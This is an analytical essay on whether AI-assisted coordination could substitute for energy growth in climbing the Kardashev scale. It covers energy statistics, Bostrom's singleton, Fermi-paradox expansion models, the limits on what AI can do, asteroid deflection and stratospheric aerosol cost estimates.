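# Could AI-enabled coordination replace energy growth as the way to higher civilisational scales?

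## How civilisations are ranked by energy, and what a substitute would have to do

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by power, the energy they use each second. The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and it has since become a popular measure of humanity's long-term progress. In its usual modern form, a Type I civilisation uses power on the scale of a planet, Type II on the scale of a star and Type III on the scale of a galaxy. Humanity falls short of Type I, and the obvious way to move up the scale is to produce more energy.

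A rival view holds that the bottleneck is coordination, which means arranging the actions of many people, firms, states or machines so that they serve a joint result and do not cancel or duplicate one another. AI makes this view more interesting because it can take over much of the sensing, forecasting, planning, matching, bargaining and checking that coordination requires. If AI did this well enough, a civilisation could perhaps do what people expect of Type I with little more energy than humanity uses today. Whether this idea makes sense depends on the meaning of "Type I", which has changed a good deal since 1964.

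### From radio signals to planets

Kardashev wanted to know how strong a radio signal from another civilisation would have to be for astronomers on Earth to detect it. A civilisation can't transmit more power than it has, so he sorted civilisations by power. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) gives Kardashev's three figures as 4 × 10^12 watts for Type I, 4 × 10^26 for Type II (the output of the Sun) and 4 × 10^37 for Type III (the output of a hundred billion Suns).

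Kardashev's Type I figure was his estimate of humanity's energy use in 1964. He described the type as a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth". *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) notes that this contradicts the common remark that humanity has yet to reach Type I. In Kardashev's scheme, Type I civilisations listen for signals that Types II and III transmit. Humanity now uses almost five times his Type I figure, so by the original definition it has already reached Type I and needs no substitute for energy growth to get there.

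The American astronomer Carl Sagan moved the goal in 1973. He noted that the types lay about ten billion times apart and proposed decimal steps between them, with Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, Type 1.1 at 10^17, and so on. He still had radio in mind, since his 10^16 watts were "for interstellar communication". On this version humanity came out at roughly 0.7. Ćirković (2015), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, wrote out the formula that Sagan's steps imply, which rearranges to

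K = (log10 P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts and K is the Kardashev index. Type I is then 10^16 watts and Type II is 10^26. Each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to K, wherever on the scale it happens.

The definition most people now know, that a Type I civilisation captures all the sunlight reaching its planet, came later still. The earliest example that Gurses cites dates from 1994. The definition now appears in popular accounts, such as Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?*, and in research papers. *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) defines Type I by the sunlight that Earth receives and puts the threshold between 10^16 and 10^17 watts. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere actually amounts to about 1.74 × 10^17 watts, which is 17 times Sagan's threshold and gives K = 1.12 on his formula. The physicist Michio Kaku, as quoted by Nielsen, added abilities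 to the energy criterion, saying that a Type I civilisation might also harness volcanoes, manipulate the weather and control earthquakes.

Type I therefore has three meanings: a civilisation like Earth's in 1964, able to listen for radio signals; a fixed amount of power; and a civilisation that controls its planet. Only Sagan's definition, the fixed amount of power, allows a calculation without further argument, so the figures below use it.

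### Where humanity stands, and how long the climb might take

The world's primary energy supply, meaning energy as taken from nature before any losses in conversion and delivery, was 600.3 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). Averaged over the year, that is 1.9 × 10^13 watts, or 19 terawatts. The base-10 logarithm of the figure in watts is 13.28, which gives a K of 0.73.

Type I is therefore only 0.27 away on the index, but reaching it would take about 526 times today's energy supply. Divided among eight billion people, today's supply is about 2.4 kilowatts each, roughly the draw of an electric kettle running continuously. At Type I, the same population would have 1.25 megawatts each.

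How long that would take depends on how energy use grows. Kardashev assumed growth of 1% a year. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, tested this against world energy data from 1965 to 2024 and found it much too low. An exponential curve with a free growth rate fits best at 2.01% a year, but a straight line that rises by 2.44 × 10^11 watts every year fits about as well. Both account for 98.7% of the variation, and on a standard criterion for comparing models they differ by 5.5, with a standard error of about 18. The two fits are so close because energy use only quadrupled over the period, and a slow exponential is almost straight over a range that short.

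Carried forward, the two fits part company completely. The table starts from 19 terawatts in 2025 and adds some other growth rates for comparison.

| Assumed growth in world energy supply | Years from 2025 to 10^16 watts |
|---|---|
| 1% a year (Kardashev's assumption) | about 630 |
| 1.7% a year (the actual rise in 2025) | about 370 |
| 2.01% a year (exponential fit, 1965–2024) | about 310 |
| 2.14% a year (average, 1964–2024) | about 290 |
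| 2.44 × 10^11 watts a year (straight-line fit, 1965–2024) | about 41,000 |

The 1.7% comes from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) and the 2.14% from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026). The choice among percentage rates matters little, because each gives an answer of a few centuries. It matters more whether growth stays proportional to current energy use. The exponential reaches Type I after 310 years, when the straight line has reached only K = 0.80.

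Gurovich acknowledges that his fits rest on the history of a single civilisation. He also acknowledges that one year's growth tends to resemble the last, so his sixty data points hold less information than sixty independent ones would, and the error bars on the 2.01% are too narrow. His dataset puts 2024 at 20.16 terawatts, a little above the 2025 figure used here, but the difference moves the exponential date by only about three years. His own comparison does not support his description of observed energy growth as "sub-exponential", since the exponential fits as well as the line. The build-up of waste heat may well rule out centuries of exponential growth on one planet, but that is a physical argument separate from the statistics.

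The uncertainty about energy growth makes it hard to judge how much coordination would matter as a substitute. If growth is exponential, Type I is roughly three centuries away, and a substitute would save a few hundred years. If growth is linear, Type I is practically out of reach through energy alone, and a substitute, if there is one, would be the only way to get there.

### What "higher" could mean

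If a higher scale simply means more power, coordination cannot replace energy growth, and no discovery about AI could change that, because K depends only on watts. Coordination might help people build power stations faster, but a civilisation would still move up the scale only by using more power.

Under this meaning, good coordination can even push a civilisation down the scale, because much primary energy is wasted. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* puts the loss at roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels, which supplied 86% of the total in 2025. The think tank Ember, in its contribution to the Energy Institute's review, puts it at two-thirds of all supply. If a perfect system removed these losses and people went on living exactly as before, humanity's K would drop from 0.73 to around 0.68 or 0.69. Thermodynamics rules out removing all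 the losses, but removing some would still lower K. Few people would call such a drop a decline, which suggests that the scale uses power as a proxy for something else.

One candidate is what the power accomplishes, such as journeys, warm rooms, tonnes of steel and completed calculations, which economists call energy services. Gurses observes that the Kardashev scale counts every watt regardless of its use, and Gurovich objects that it ranks a wasteful civilisation equal to one that does far more with the same power. Both propose revisions that include computation. Gurses adds an efficiency term to K so that the index tracks operations per second. If the scale should measure services or operations, coordination can in principle replace energy, and the disagreement is over how much.

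There is a fair case for ranking civilisations by watts alone, because services and energy use have tended to rise together. Energy Institute figures partly support this. Over the past 75 years, world energy demand grew six-fold and the world economy 14-fold, so output per unit of energy rose by a factor of about 2.3. That increase does not measure coordination alone, because it combines any improvement in coordination with better engines, better materials and a shift towards less energy-intensive work.

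The other candidate is control over the planet's condition, such as the ability to keep the climate within chosen bounds, stop an epidemic or deflect an asteroid. This is closest to what Kaku describes, but its link with total power is even looser. A civilisation could capture all the sunlight that falls on its planet, use it for other purposes and still not control its climate, while another might keep its climate steady with a small amount of energy applied in the right places. Control also has no natural unit, so claims about it are harder to check than claims about services. "Planetary control" has to be defined as a particular outcome within a stated range before anyone can estimate how much energy it requires.

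It is therefore meaningful to ask whether coordination can replace energy for services and control, but not for power. Much of the disagreement comes from people switching between the three.

### The energy-equivalent factor

Improvements as different as a better delivery schedule and a better climate policy can be compared by their energy-equivalent factors. An improvement's factor is how many times as much energy it would take to get the same result without it. A factor of f is worth log10(f)/10 on the Kardashev index, because multiplying a civilisation's energy use by f would raise its index by that amount.

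Two half-empty lorries, for example, drive the same route on the same day and burn 30 litres of diesel each. A dispatcher puts both loads on one lorry, which burns 40 litres because it is heavier. The same goods now arrive using 40 litres instead of 60, so the factor is 1.5. If everything a civilisation did improved by as much, the gain would be equivalent to 0.018 on K. Any energy the dispatcher's computers use must be added to the 40 litres.

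The size of an efficiency gain depends on where energy use is measured. According to Ember, an electric vehicle needs less than a third of the energy of a comparable combustion vehicle, an apparent gain of a little over a factor of 3. But Gurses estimates that the world used 2.3 units of primary energy for each unit of electricity delivered in 2025. Measured in primary energy, and ignoring the smaller losses in refining oil, the gain falls to a factor of about 1.3. It will rise again as solar and wind power replace plants that burn fuel. Humanity's K is based on primary energy, so efficiency gains compared with it should be too.

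These factors can be multiplied when two improvements act one after the other on the same task. For example, merging loads (1.5) and then running the merged load on an electric lorry (1.3) gives about 2. Multiplying overstates the gain when both improvements remove the same waste, as when a route planner and a load planner are both credited with the same cancelled trip. It overstates the gain badly when the improvements apply to different tasks. Suppose freight takes 10% of a civilisation's energy and improves by 1.5, heating takes 30% and improves by 2, and nothing else changes. Multiplying gives 3, but the civilisation still needs 82% of the energy it used before, so the overall factor is 1.22.

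In general, if each task i takes a share s_i of total energy and improves by a factor f_i, the overall factor is

F = 1 / (s_1/f_1 + s_2/f_2 + …).

As some tasks become more efficient, those that improve least soon account for most of the total energy use. Gurses estimates that data centres used about 0.7% of the world's primary energy in 2025. If they needed no energy at all, civilisation's overall energy efficiency would improve by a factor of only 1.007.

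To match Type I in services on today's energy, coordination would have to raise overall services per joule by a factor of about 500. The formula then allows no more than 0.2% of present energy use to go unimproved, so smelting, flying, cooking and heating would all have to yield several hundred times as much per joule. If energy supply also grew ten-fold, coordination would still have to provide a factor of about 50.

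A supporter of coordination could answer this arithmetic in two ways. First, the shares in the formula describe how people use energy now. A civilisation that mostly wanted computation would give it a far larger share, so gains in computing would yield a factor much larger than 1.007. Second, the goal could be control instead of services. Someone who wants a stable climate needs that one outcome and doesn't need every oven to be 500 times better, so the right comparison is with the energy it would take to force that outcome. This comparison gives an enormous factor for some outcomes, but it gives none for others, such as every country keeping a fishing treaty, because no amount of energy could force them.

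## The argument that coordination, not energy, is the limit

The case for coordination is strongest where the goal is control over the planet's condition. The argument draws on astrobiology, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and philosophical work on world order, and its supporters seldom spell out every step. In full it runs like this:

1. Humanity already commands enough power to change the condition of the whole planet.
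2. It fails to steer those changes mainly because people, firms and states act at cross purposes.
3. AI can remove much of this failure.
4. Acting together takes little more energy than acting at cross purposes.
5. Humanity's control over its planet can therefore grow faster than its energy use.

The first four statements are empirical, and any of them could be false. If they are all true, the fifth follows, but it is a weaker claim than it seems because control could grow faster than energy use and still require much more energy.

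The claim about power is the most secure. Humanity uses 19 terawatts, about a 9,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. With that much power, people have altered more than half of the planet's land surface and changed its climate, and they now move several times as much phosphorus each year as natural processes do. The claim about cross purposes is harder to establish because it concerns causes. Humanity might also fail to steer the planet because it lacks the necessary understanding or equipment.

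### Power without steering

Humanity lacks what astrobiologists call planetary intelligence, which is collective knowledge that a planet's inhabitants gather and apply on a planetary scale, so that it becomes part of how the air, the oceans and life work. They divide the history of an inhabited planet into four stages. In an immature biosphere, life is too sparse to affect the planet much. In a mature biosphere, such as Earth's after oxygen built up about 2.5 billion years ago, living things help to regulate the atmosphere. The third and present stage is an immature technosphere. A technosphere is all of a civilisation's technology and the organisations that run it, and at this stage the civilisation changes the planet unintentionally. In a mature technosphere, it would change the planet deliberately and keep within limits that allow both civilisation and the biosphere to last.

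On this scheme Earth has less planetary intelligence now than it had before humans, because industry is wearing away the conditions it depends on. The scheme also includes a ratio that could in principle replace K as a measure of progress. It compares how fast a civilisation grows with how fast the climate responds by itself, and a value above 1 means that the civilisation is forcing the climate faster than natural processes can adjust. The ratio is calculated from birth rates, the largest population the planet can carry, carbon dioxide per person, the climate's sensitivity and the range of temperatures the civilisation can tolerate, and does not include total power. Two civilisations with the same K could therefore have quite different prospects, as the coordination argument implies. But the models behind the ratio are highly simplified, and they can't be used to measure how much of humanity's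 present trouble comes from poor coordination.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, give a darker account, in which growth itself becomes the danger. They start from research on cities, where wages, patents and crime rise faster than population, roughly as N^β, with N the number of inhabitants and β about 1.2. The growth equation that goes with this research is

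dN/dt = (Y₀/E) N^β − (R/E) N,

where Y₀ sets the scale of the population's resources, R is what it takes to maintain one person and E is what it takes to add one. When β is above 1 and the population is large, the first term dominates, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. At β = 1.2 each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many of them would fit into less than eight times the length of the first. Since no city can do that, it has to collapse or else innovate in a way that resets the equation. The resets must also come faster and faster, at intervals proportional to 1/N^(β−1).

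Wong and Bartlett suggest that digital networks are turning the world into one such city. Eventually the time between resets becomes shorter than the time it takes to innovate, and the civilisation burns out. It can escape if it sees where it is heading early enough and learns to put stability before growth. They call this a homeostatic awakening, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps internal conditions such as temperature steady.

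They acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for the hypothesis, and the available data do not favour it. World population growth is slowing. Gurovich found that a straight line fits energy use since 1965 as well as an exponential does, which is hard to reconcile with growth that keeps accelerating.

Their account also raises a problem for the hope that AI will do the coordinating. Wong and Bartlett think AI could raise β, because artificial agents can interact without the human limits on time and attention. They calculate that above β = 2, the intervals between resets add up to a finite total, so the civilisation cannot last beyond a certain date. That threshold holds only if the population grows by equal amounts from one reset to the next. If it grows by equal proportions, the total is finite for any β above 1, so the danger exists even without AI.

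Wong and Bartlett's historical examples are more useful than their equation. They list three "mini-awakenings": the ban on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the reduction of the world's nuclear arsenal from over 70,000 warheads to under 14,000, and the moratorium on whaling agreed in 1982. In each case governments saw a danger and changed course without needing more energy. These cases support the claim that agreement was what had been lacking, although Wong and Bartlett note that whaling was already declining for other reasons. None of the cases involved AI, so they don't show how much it would add.

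All three were also agreements to stop doing something. Stopping takes hardly any energy, so the fourth premise holds almost automatically. Global warming is a harder case because ending carbon emissions would require replacing the equipment that burns fossil fuels, which still supply most of the world's energy. Disagreement explains some of the delay, but even a perfectly united humanity would need energy, materials and decades to build the replacements.

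### How much unity steering requires

Planetary intelligence does not require a world government. Its proponents expect it to arise from many centres that respond to one another, and they doubt that rule by a benevolent dictator would count, because the control would be local. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) focuses on authority instead. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

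The two ideas are more similar than they look, because Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a world in which every advanced culture had come to hold the same values, or in which everybody followed a moral code that favoured those who kept it. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a rush into space that uses up resources everyone might have shared.

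Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains probably the boldest statement that coordination is the limit. Bostrom describes a "wise singleton" as a system that is patient, understands existential risks (those that could permanently ruin a civilisation's future), and faces no intelligent opposition or competition. His "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" is the minimum capability such a system would need to colonise and re-engineer much of the accessible universe. He considers this threshold low, and thinks a wise singleton with only the technology and intellect of present-day humanity would already be past it.

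If he is right, humanity has all the power it needs to begin, but it lacks unity and patience. The threshold still measures success by how much of the universe the singleton can eventually put to use, so energy growth is the goal and coordination is the means of reaching it safely. The definition also stipulates that nobody opposes the singleton, whereas anyone making the coordination argument has to explain how AI would bring that about.

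But if a singleton goes bad, Bostrom points out, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, with no better-run neighbour to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. Some kinds of singleton would also add layers of bureaucracy, and he leaves open whether the losses would exceed the gains from coordination.

### City-states and empire-states

A civilisation that learns to steer itself might stop growing, or it might grow faster than ever. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) contrasts two models. An "empire-state" spreads from star to star and keeps adding resources, while a "city-state" stays compact and tries to become more efficient, above all in computation. He expects advanced civilisations to be more like city-states.

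Ćirković's main reason is that a postbiological civilisation, made up of machines or of minds copied into computers, would lack the motive to expand. The drive to fill every available space is a product of natural selection, he argues, and such a civilisation would have no genes to pass on. It would also have practical reasons not to expand. Travel between the stars will probably continue to take a lot of resources, and a realm that grows too large loses efficiency through delays and noise in its communications. Resources at home also last longer than people assume. Fusion in a star turns less than 1% of its mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of the dead star that remains holds at least ten times as much. His political reason is that forces raised for conquest can be turned on a state's own citizens.

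The idea has a physical basis in an earlier paper. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, assume that advanced civilisations want to process as much information as they can from each unit of energy. For conventional computing, the most information that an amount of energy ΔE can process at temperature T is

I_max = ΔE / (kT ln 2),

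where k is Boltzmann's constant. Colder computers can therefore do more with each joule, and the two authors predict that civilisations will migrate towards the cold outer regions of the galaxy. They conclude that astronomers should abandon Kardashev's classification or modify it heavily.

By the formula, cooling a computer from room temperature, about 300 kelvin, to the 2.7 kelvin of the radiation that fills space would multiply its computation per joule by roughly 110. That is equivalent to having 110 times as much energy, or a rise of 0.2 on the Kardashev index. It is an upper bound, since Ćirković and Bradbury say that real computers cannot get quite that cold. The step from Type II to Type III is a rise of 1.0, or a factor of ten billion, so an empire that wanted as much computation as possible would achieve far more than a city-state that relied on cold alone. The case for the city-state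 therefore depends on whether advanced civilisations care more about efficiency than about total computation. Ćirković and Bradbury assume that all of them will maximise efficiency, and call this the most controversial of their eight assumptions.

These models also start much higher up the scale than humanity. Ćirković's city-state uses all the energy of its home planetary system, which makes it a Type II civilisation with about five trillion times humanity's present supply. He offers a reason to stop short of Type III, but no reason to think that a civilisation at humanity's level, K = 0.73, could skip Type I.

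### When restraint has competitors

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that civilisations that expand will tend to displace those that choose restraint. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy is old enough for one to have spread across it. One type of answer is that advanced civilisations choose not to spread. Wiley replies that practically all of them would have to make this choice, because a single exception could fill the galaxy.

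Wiley also doubts that restraint would last. In a model by the physicist Geoffrey Landis, each new colony either founds further colonies or never does. If few enough colonies do, the settled region stops growing once restrained colonies surround the others. Wiley reran the model, changing it only to let colonies switch between the two attitudes. In his example, one in three new colonies was expansionist and the chance of a switch was 1% at each step, and the restrained colonies no longer contained the expansion. With any chance above zero, expansion eventually reaches every site, so restraint would have to be permanent as well as universal.

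The same reasoning applies on Earth. If one country limits its energy use for a common goal and a rival does not, the rival may end up with more industry and more weapons. A singleton would have no rivals, which may be the best argument for having one. Ćirković mentions that efficient city-states might instead unite to contain would-be empires. But containment requires forces that can act at a distance, which take energy, and he warns that such forces could turn against citizens at home.

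*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) argues that fast growth may be unsustainable. Human populations that grow exponentially often exhaust their resources, and some have collapsed. If the same happens elsewhere, fast-growing civilisations die out, and the slower-growing ones that survive are too spread out or too quiet for us to have noticed them.

Geometry gives this reply some support. The engineer Colin McInnes worked out how long a population growing at 1% a year could keep its density constant by spreading outwards. The volume it occupies must grow by 1% a year, so the radius must grow by a third of a percent. At a radius of 300 light-years, that is one light-year per year, so the frontier would have to move at the speed of light. Starting from a sphere the size of Earth, the population reaches that radius in about 8,000 years. After that, its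 density must rise whatever the civilisation does.

Wiley doesn't think this protects civilisations that restrain their growth. He argues that a civilisation could limit its population in settled regions and keep growing only at the frontier. The collapse of one colony wouldn't bring down the rest, because so few people could travel between them. In his example, a solar system sends out 200 colonists every 20 years, split among four neighbours, and 50 newcomers in two decades are unlikely to ruin any of them. His historical evidence is weaker. He contrasts the !Kung San of the Kalahari, whom Haqq-Misra and Baum cite as a slow-growing people, with the Western societies that spread over much of the planet, but a few centuries of Western expansion cannot show that such growth is sustainable.

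Haqq-Misra and Baum concede that the limits to exponential growth may lie beyond the planet, and that a civilisation might grow safely until it had settled a whole solar system. If so, the sustainability argument does not rule out a civilisation reaching Type I, or even Type II.

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, questions the motive for expansion instead. A forager who has had a lucky day loses little by sharing the surplus, and may later survive because the favour is returned. Cooperation is beneficial in such cases because extra resources bring smaller and smaller benefits. He defines diminishing returns as benefits that grow more slowly than any root of the resources used (square root, cube root and so on). Logarithmic growth fits this definition, and studies have found that life satisfaction rises roughly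 as the logarithm of income. If superintelligent AIs are under the same evolutionary pressure, rich civilisations should become more cooperative and see little point in using up a galaxy.

The evidence that wealth makes people more cooperative is mixed. Vallstrom reports two findings from experiments in which one player proposes how to divide a sum with another. When the second player can reject the offer, unfair offers are rejected less often if the sum is large. But when the second player cannot reject it, the first gives away a smaller share of a large sum than of a small one.

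Logarithmic benefits also have no upper limit. Each tenfold increase in resources adds the same benefit as the last, just as it adds 0.1 to K each time. The climb from Type I to Type II would bring ten such gains, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on what it required. Vallstrom also shows that no civilisation can colonise space exponentially for long, because colonies take up room. This limit should not reassure civilisations that restrain their growth, since he estimates that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could still settle the whole Milky Way in about 500,000 years.

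The two replies do not strengthen each other. Haqq-Misra and Baum expect fast-growing civilisations to ruin themselves, while Vallstrom thinks that cooperative pressure usually solves problems such as nuclear war and the overuse of resources, so unsustainability explains little. Both replies can cite the silence of the galaxy as evidence, but the galaxy would also be silent if it were empty. The selection objection therefore stands, and the coordination argument must also assume that those who choose control rather than growth can keep everyone else from outgrowing them.

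### What holds intelligence back

Even without competitors, the argument relies on AI to remove much of the failure to coordinate. This would require what Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He first gave this definition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he also considered what would still slow such a system down. He asked about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done when a little more intelligence becomes available, and what else is in short supply.

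He named five limits. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, applies them to fields such as drug discovery. They also apply to planetary coordination.

| Limit on what intelligence can do | An example from coordination |
|---|---|
| The outside world has its own pace | A new power line takes years to build, however quickly AI plans it |
| Some problems need data that nobody has | AI cannot check emissions that no instrument measures |
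| Some systems are intrinsically complex | Weather forecasts lose accuracy within weeks |
| People may resist, or must stay involved | A parliament can reject an excellent plan |
| Physical laws set hard limits | Pumping water uphill takes a minimum amount of energy |

Human behaviour is the limit on AI that most weakens the coordination argument. The argument blames humanity's failure on people, firms and states acting at cross purposes, and expects AI to overcome this. Amodei counts the behaviour of people and governments among the things that intelligence cannot easily change. Both can be right if AI can help a great deal where people want compatible things but lack the information to arrange them, and much less where their interests conflict.

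He was still optimistic about AI, and expected it to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speedup. A similar speedup in coordination would be valuable, but it would save time, and there is no fixed rate for converting time saved into energy.

A more recent argument is that practice is also a limit, because most skills can be learned only by doing, and AI companies lack the data their systems would need to practise most real-world tasks. If so, AI systems will become broadly competent only through slow and expensive use in the world. Planetary coordination would be especially hard to learn this way. An AI can play millions of games of chess against itself, but the world negotiates a climate treaty only a few times in a generation, and the results take decades to appear. Simulations could help if they captured how governments behave.

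Other critics think Amodei overstated the limits. A very large number of AIs, far more capable than the best humans, might find ways round most of them. Robots could run experiments many times faster than people do, and better models could extract more from the same data. These critics may well be right about the pace of science, but they also expect energy production to grow enormously, along with the number of robots, factories and computers.

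## Steering a planet with small, well-timed inputs

The coordination argument requires better decisions to substitute for energy, which they can do in some physical systems. A railway worker who pulls the lever for a set of points uses a few hundred joules to divert a 400-tonne train travelling at 110 km/h, which has nearly 200 million joules of kinetic energy. An action's leverage is the ratio of the energy flow it redirects to the energy it uses, which here is roughly a million. The worker has to pull the lever before the train arrives, so knowing the timetable matters more than strength.

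An input can have high leverage but a small energy-equivalent factor if the next best method also needs little energy. Asteroids, sunlight and the weather all offer planetary-scale leverage, but differ in how much of it comes from information.

### Pushing an asteroid early

An asteroid hits Earth only if both reach the same point at the same moment. Earth moves its own width along its orbit in about seven minutes, so a small change in the asteroid's timing is enough to make it miss.

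Suppose a spacecraft slows an asteroid on a nearly circular orbit by a small amount, Δv. The orbit shrinks slightly, and each lap becomes shorter by a fraction 3Δv/v, where v is the orbital speed. The asteroid gains a little on its old schedule with every lap, and after a time t it is ahead by about

Δs ≈ 3 Δv t.

This is the simplest case of a general deflection formula used in *Parameter-space study of kinetic-impactor mission design* (Payez and Schoenmaekers, 2017). It gives a Δv of 0.7 cm/s to shift an asteroid by one Earth radius in ten years, close to the rule of thumb of about 1 cm/s in Park and Mazanek's *Mission Functionality for Deflecting Earth-Crossing Asteroids/Comets*.

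With ten times as much warning, the asteroid needs a tenth of the velocity change (Δv). The energy that goes into changing its motion is proportional to the square of Δv, so it falls to a hundredth. But a collision transfers momentum, which is mass times velocity, so at a given impact speed the spacecraft needs a tenth of the mass and its kinetic energy falls only to a tenth. Ten times the warning therefore has an energy-equivalent factor of 10 for this method.

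NASA tested the method in September 2022, when its DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues, 2023) gives the spacecraft's mass as 579 kilograms, and its velocity figures imply an impact speed of 6.1 kilometres per second. The spacecraft's kinetic energy was therefore 1.1 × 10^10 joules, about the energy in 300 litres of diesel. The impact slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second and shortened its orbit of nearly 12 hours by 33 minutes.

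The spacecraft's own momentum accounts for only about half of this change. Rock flew back out of the crater and pushed the asteroid the other way, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. For a head-on impact,

M Δv ≈ β m U,

where M is the asteroid's mass, m and U are the spacecraft's mass and speed, and β is the factor by which the flying rock multiplies the push. Cheng and colleagues did not know how dense Dimorphos was, so they could only place β between 2.2 and 4.9. Newer work favours the bottom of that range. Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026), in *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection*, tracked the pair's path around the Sun and found a β of 2.0 ± 0.3. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, reconstructed the debris from images and got 2.13 ± 0.19.

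The two methods differ enough that their agreement is good evidence about Dimorphos. Other asteroids may respond differently, since simulations and laboratory tests give values of β from about 1 to 6. The size of the plume is also a poor guide to the extra push. In the best-studied reconstruction by Song and colleagues, debris faster than one metre per second made up 4% of the ejected mass but supplied 71% of that push.

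If a body like Dimorphos orbited the Sun alone, an equally effective impact would shift it by one Earth radius in 25 years. The table applies the same formula to other warning times, using a mass of 2.9 × 10^9 kilograms, calculated from the density Makadia and colleagues found.

| Warning time | Velocity change needed | Energy in the asteroid's changed motion | Impacts like DART's |
|---|---|---|---|
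| 1 year | 67 mm/s | 6.5 million joules | 25 |
| 10 years | 6.7 mm/s | 65,000 joules | 2.5 |
| 100 years | 0.67 mm/s | 650 joules | 0.25 |

The one-year estimate is approximate because the formula assumes that the change builds up over several orbits. All the estimates are slightly optimistic because Earth's gravity pulls in bodies that would otherwise just miss. For very short warning times, the only option the National Academies list is civil defence, such as shelter and evacuation.

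If Dimorphos struck Earth at 20 kilometres per second, a typical speed for an asteroid impact, it would release about 6 × 10^17 joules. Preventing this with one DART-like impact 25 years earlier would therefore have a leverage of about 50 million. Including the roughly 150 tonnes of kerosene burned by the launch rocket reduces the leverage to around 100,000.

Early warning reduces the push needed, but heavier asteroids still need a larger one. Ahrens and Harris (1992), in *Near Earth asteroid orbit perturbation and fragmentation*, estimated that dealing with bodies 0.1, 1 and 10 kilometres wide, years to decades before impact, would take nuclear explosions of a few kilotons, megatons and gigatons of TNT respectively. The energy rises with the asteroid's mass, which increases a thousandfold for each tenfold increase in width.

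A small push can deflect an asteroid much further if the asteroid then passes close to a planet. In *Threat Mitigation*, a 2006 white paper, Schweickart, Chapman and colleagues considered the asteroid Apophis, which then seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth in 2036. (Later tracking ruled this out.) To hit Earth, Apophis would have had to cross a "keyhole", a strip of space only 600 metres wide, as it passed Earth in 2029. Changing its velocity by two millionths of a metre per second in about 2027 would have made it miss the keyhole. After the 2029 pass, preventing the impact would have taken a change of about five centimetres per second, 25,000 times as much. They calculated that a one-tonne spacecraft could have made the smaller change by hovering near Apophis for 20 days and pulling it with its gravity, using about 10 kilograms of fuel.

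Some other asteroids would be nearly as easy to deflect. *Required deflection impulses as a function of time before impact* (2019) simulated 10,000 asteroids on course for Earth and found that a fraction of them needed less than a tenth of the average push, and that this fraction grew with the warning time. But the asteroids that are easiest to deflect are also the hardest to identify as threats, as Lu (2019) points out in *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids*. A close pass magnifies a small error in the measured orbit as much as it magnifies a small push. Schweickart and colleagues expected that even if Apophis was on course to hit Earth, tracking would have put the probability of impact at no more than 1 in 125 when the mission had to launch. A government would have had to pay for a mission that seemed at least 99% likely to be unnecessary.

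### Turning back sunlight

Cooling the planet would redirect a much larger energy flow. In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide roughly 20 kilometres up. The gas would turn into fine droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter some sunlight back into space. Rain doesn't reach that height, so the droplets would stay up for a year or so instead of a few days. Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so reflecting one watt per square metre would redirect 5.1 × 10^14 watts, about 27 times humanity's energy use.

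*Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years* (Smith and Wagner, 2018) provides a basis for roughly estimating the energy needed to deliver the sulphur. It describes a programme that starts with about 4,000 flights a year and adds another 4,000 each year. The programme costs about $1,500 per tonne of material and averages $2.25 billion a year. Those figures imply an average of 1.5 million tonnes and 32,000 flights a year, or 47 tonnes per flight.

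Estimates of how much sulphur dioxide would hold back one watt per square metre vary, but ten million tonnes a year is a reasonable round figure. Delivering it would take about 210,000 flights a year, each carrying 47 tonnes. If every flight burned 20 tonnes of fuel, the fleet would use about 6 gigawatts averaged over the year, giving a leverage (power held back divided by power used) of nearly 90,000. Even if the whole $15 billion a year went on jet fuel at 80 cents a kilogram, the fleet would use 26 gigawatts and the leverage would still be about 20,000.

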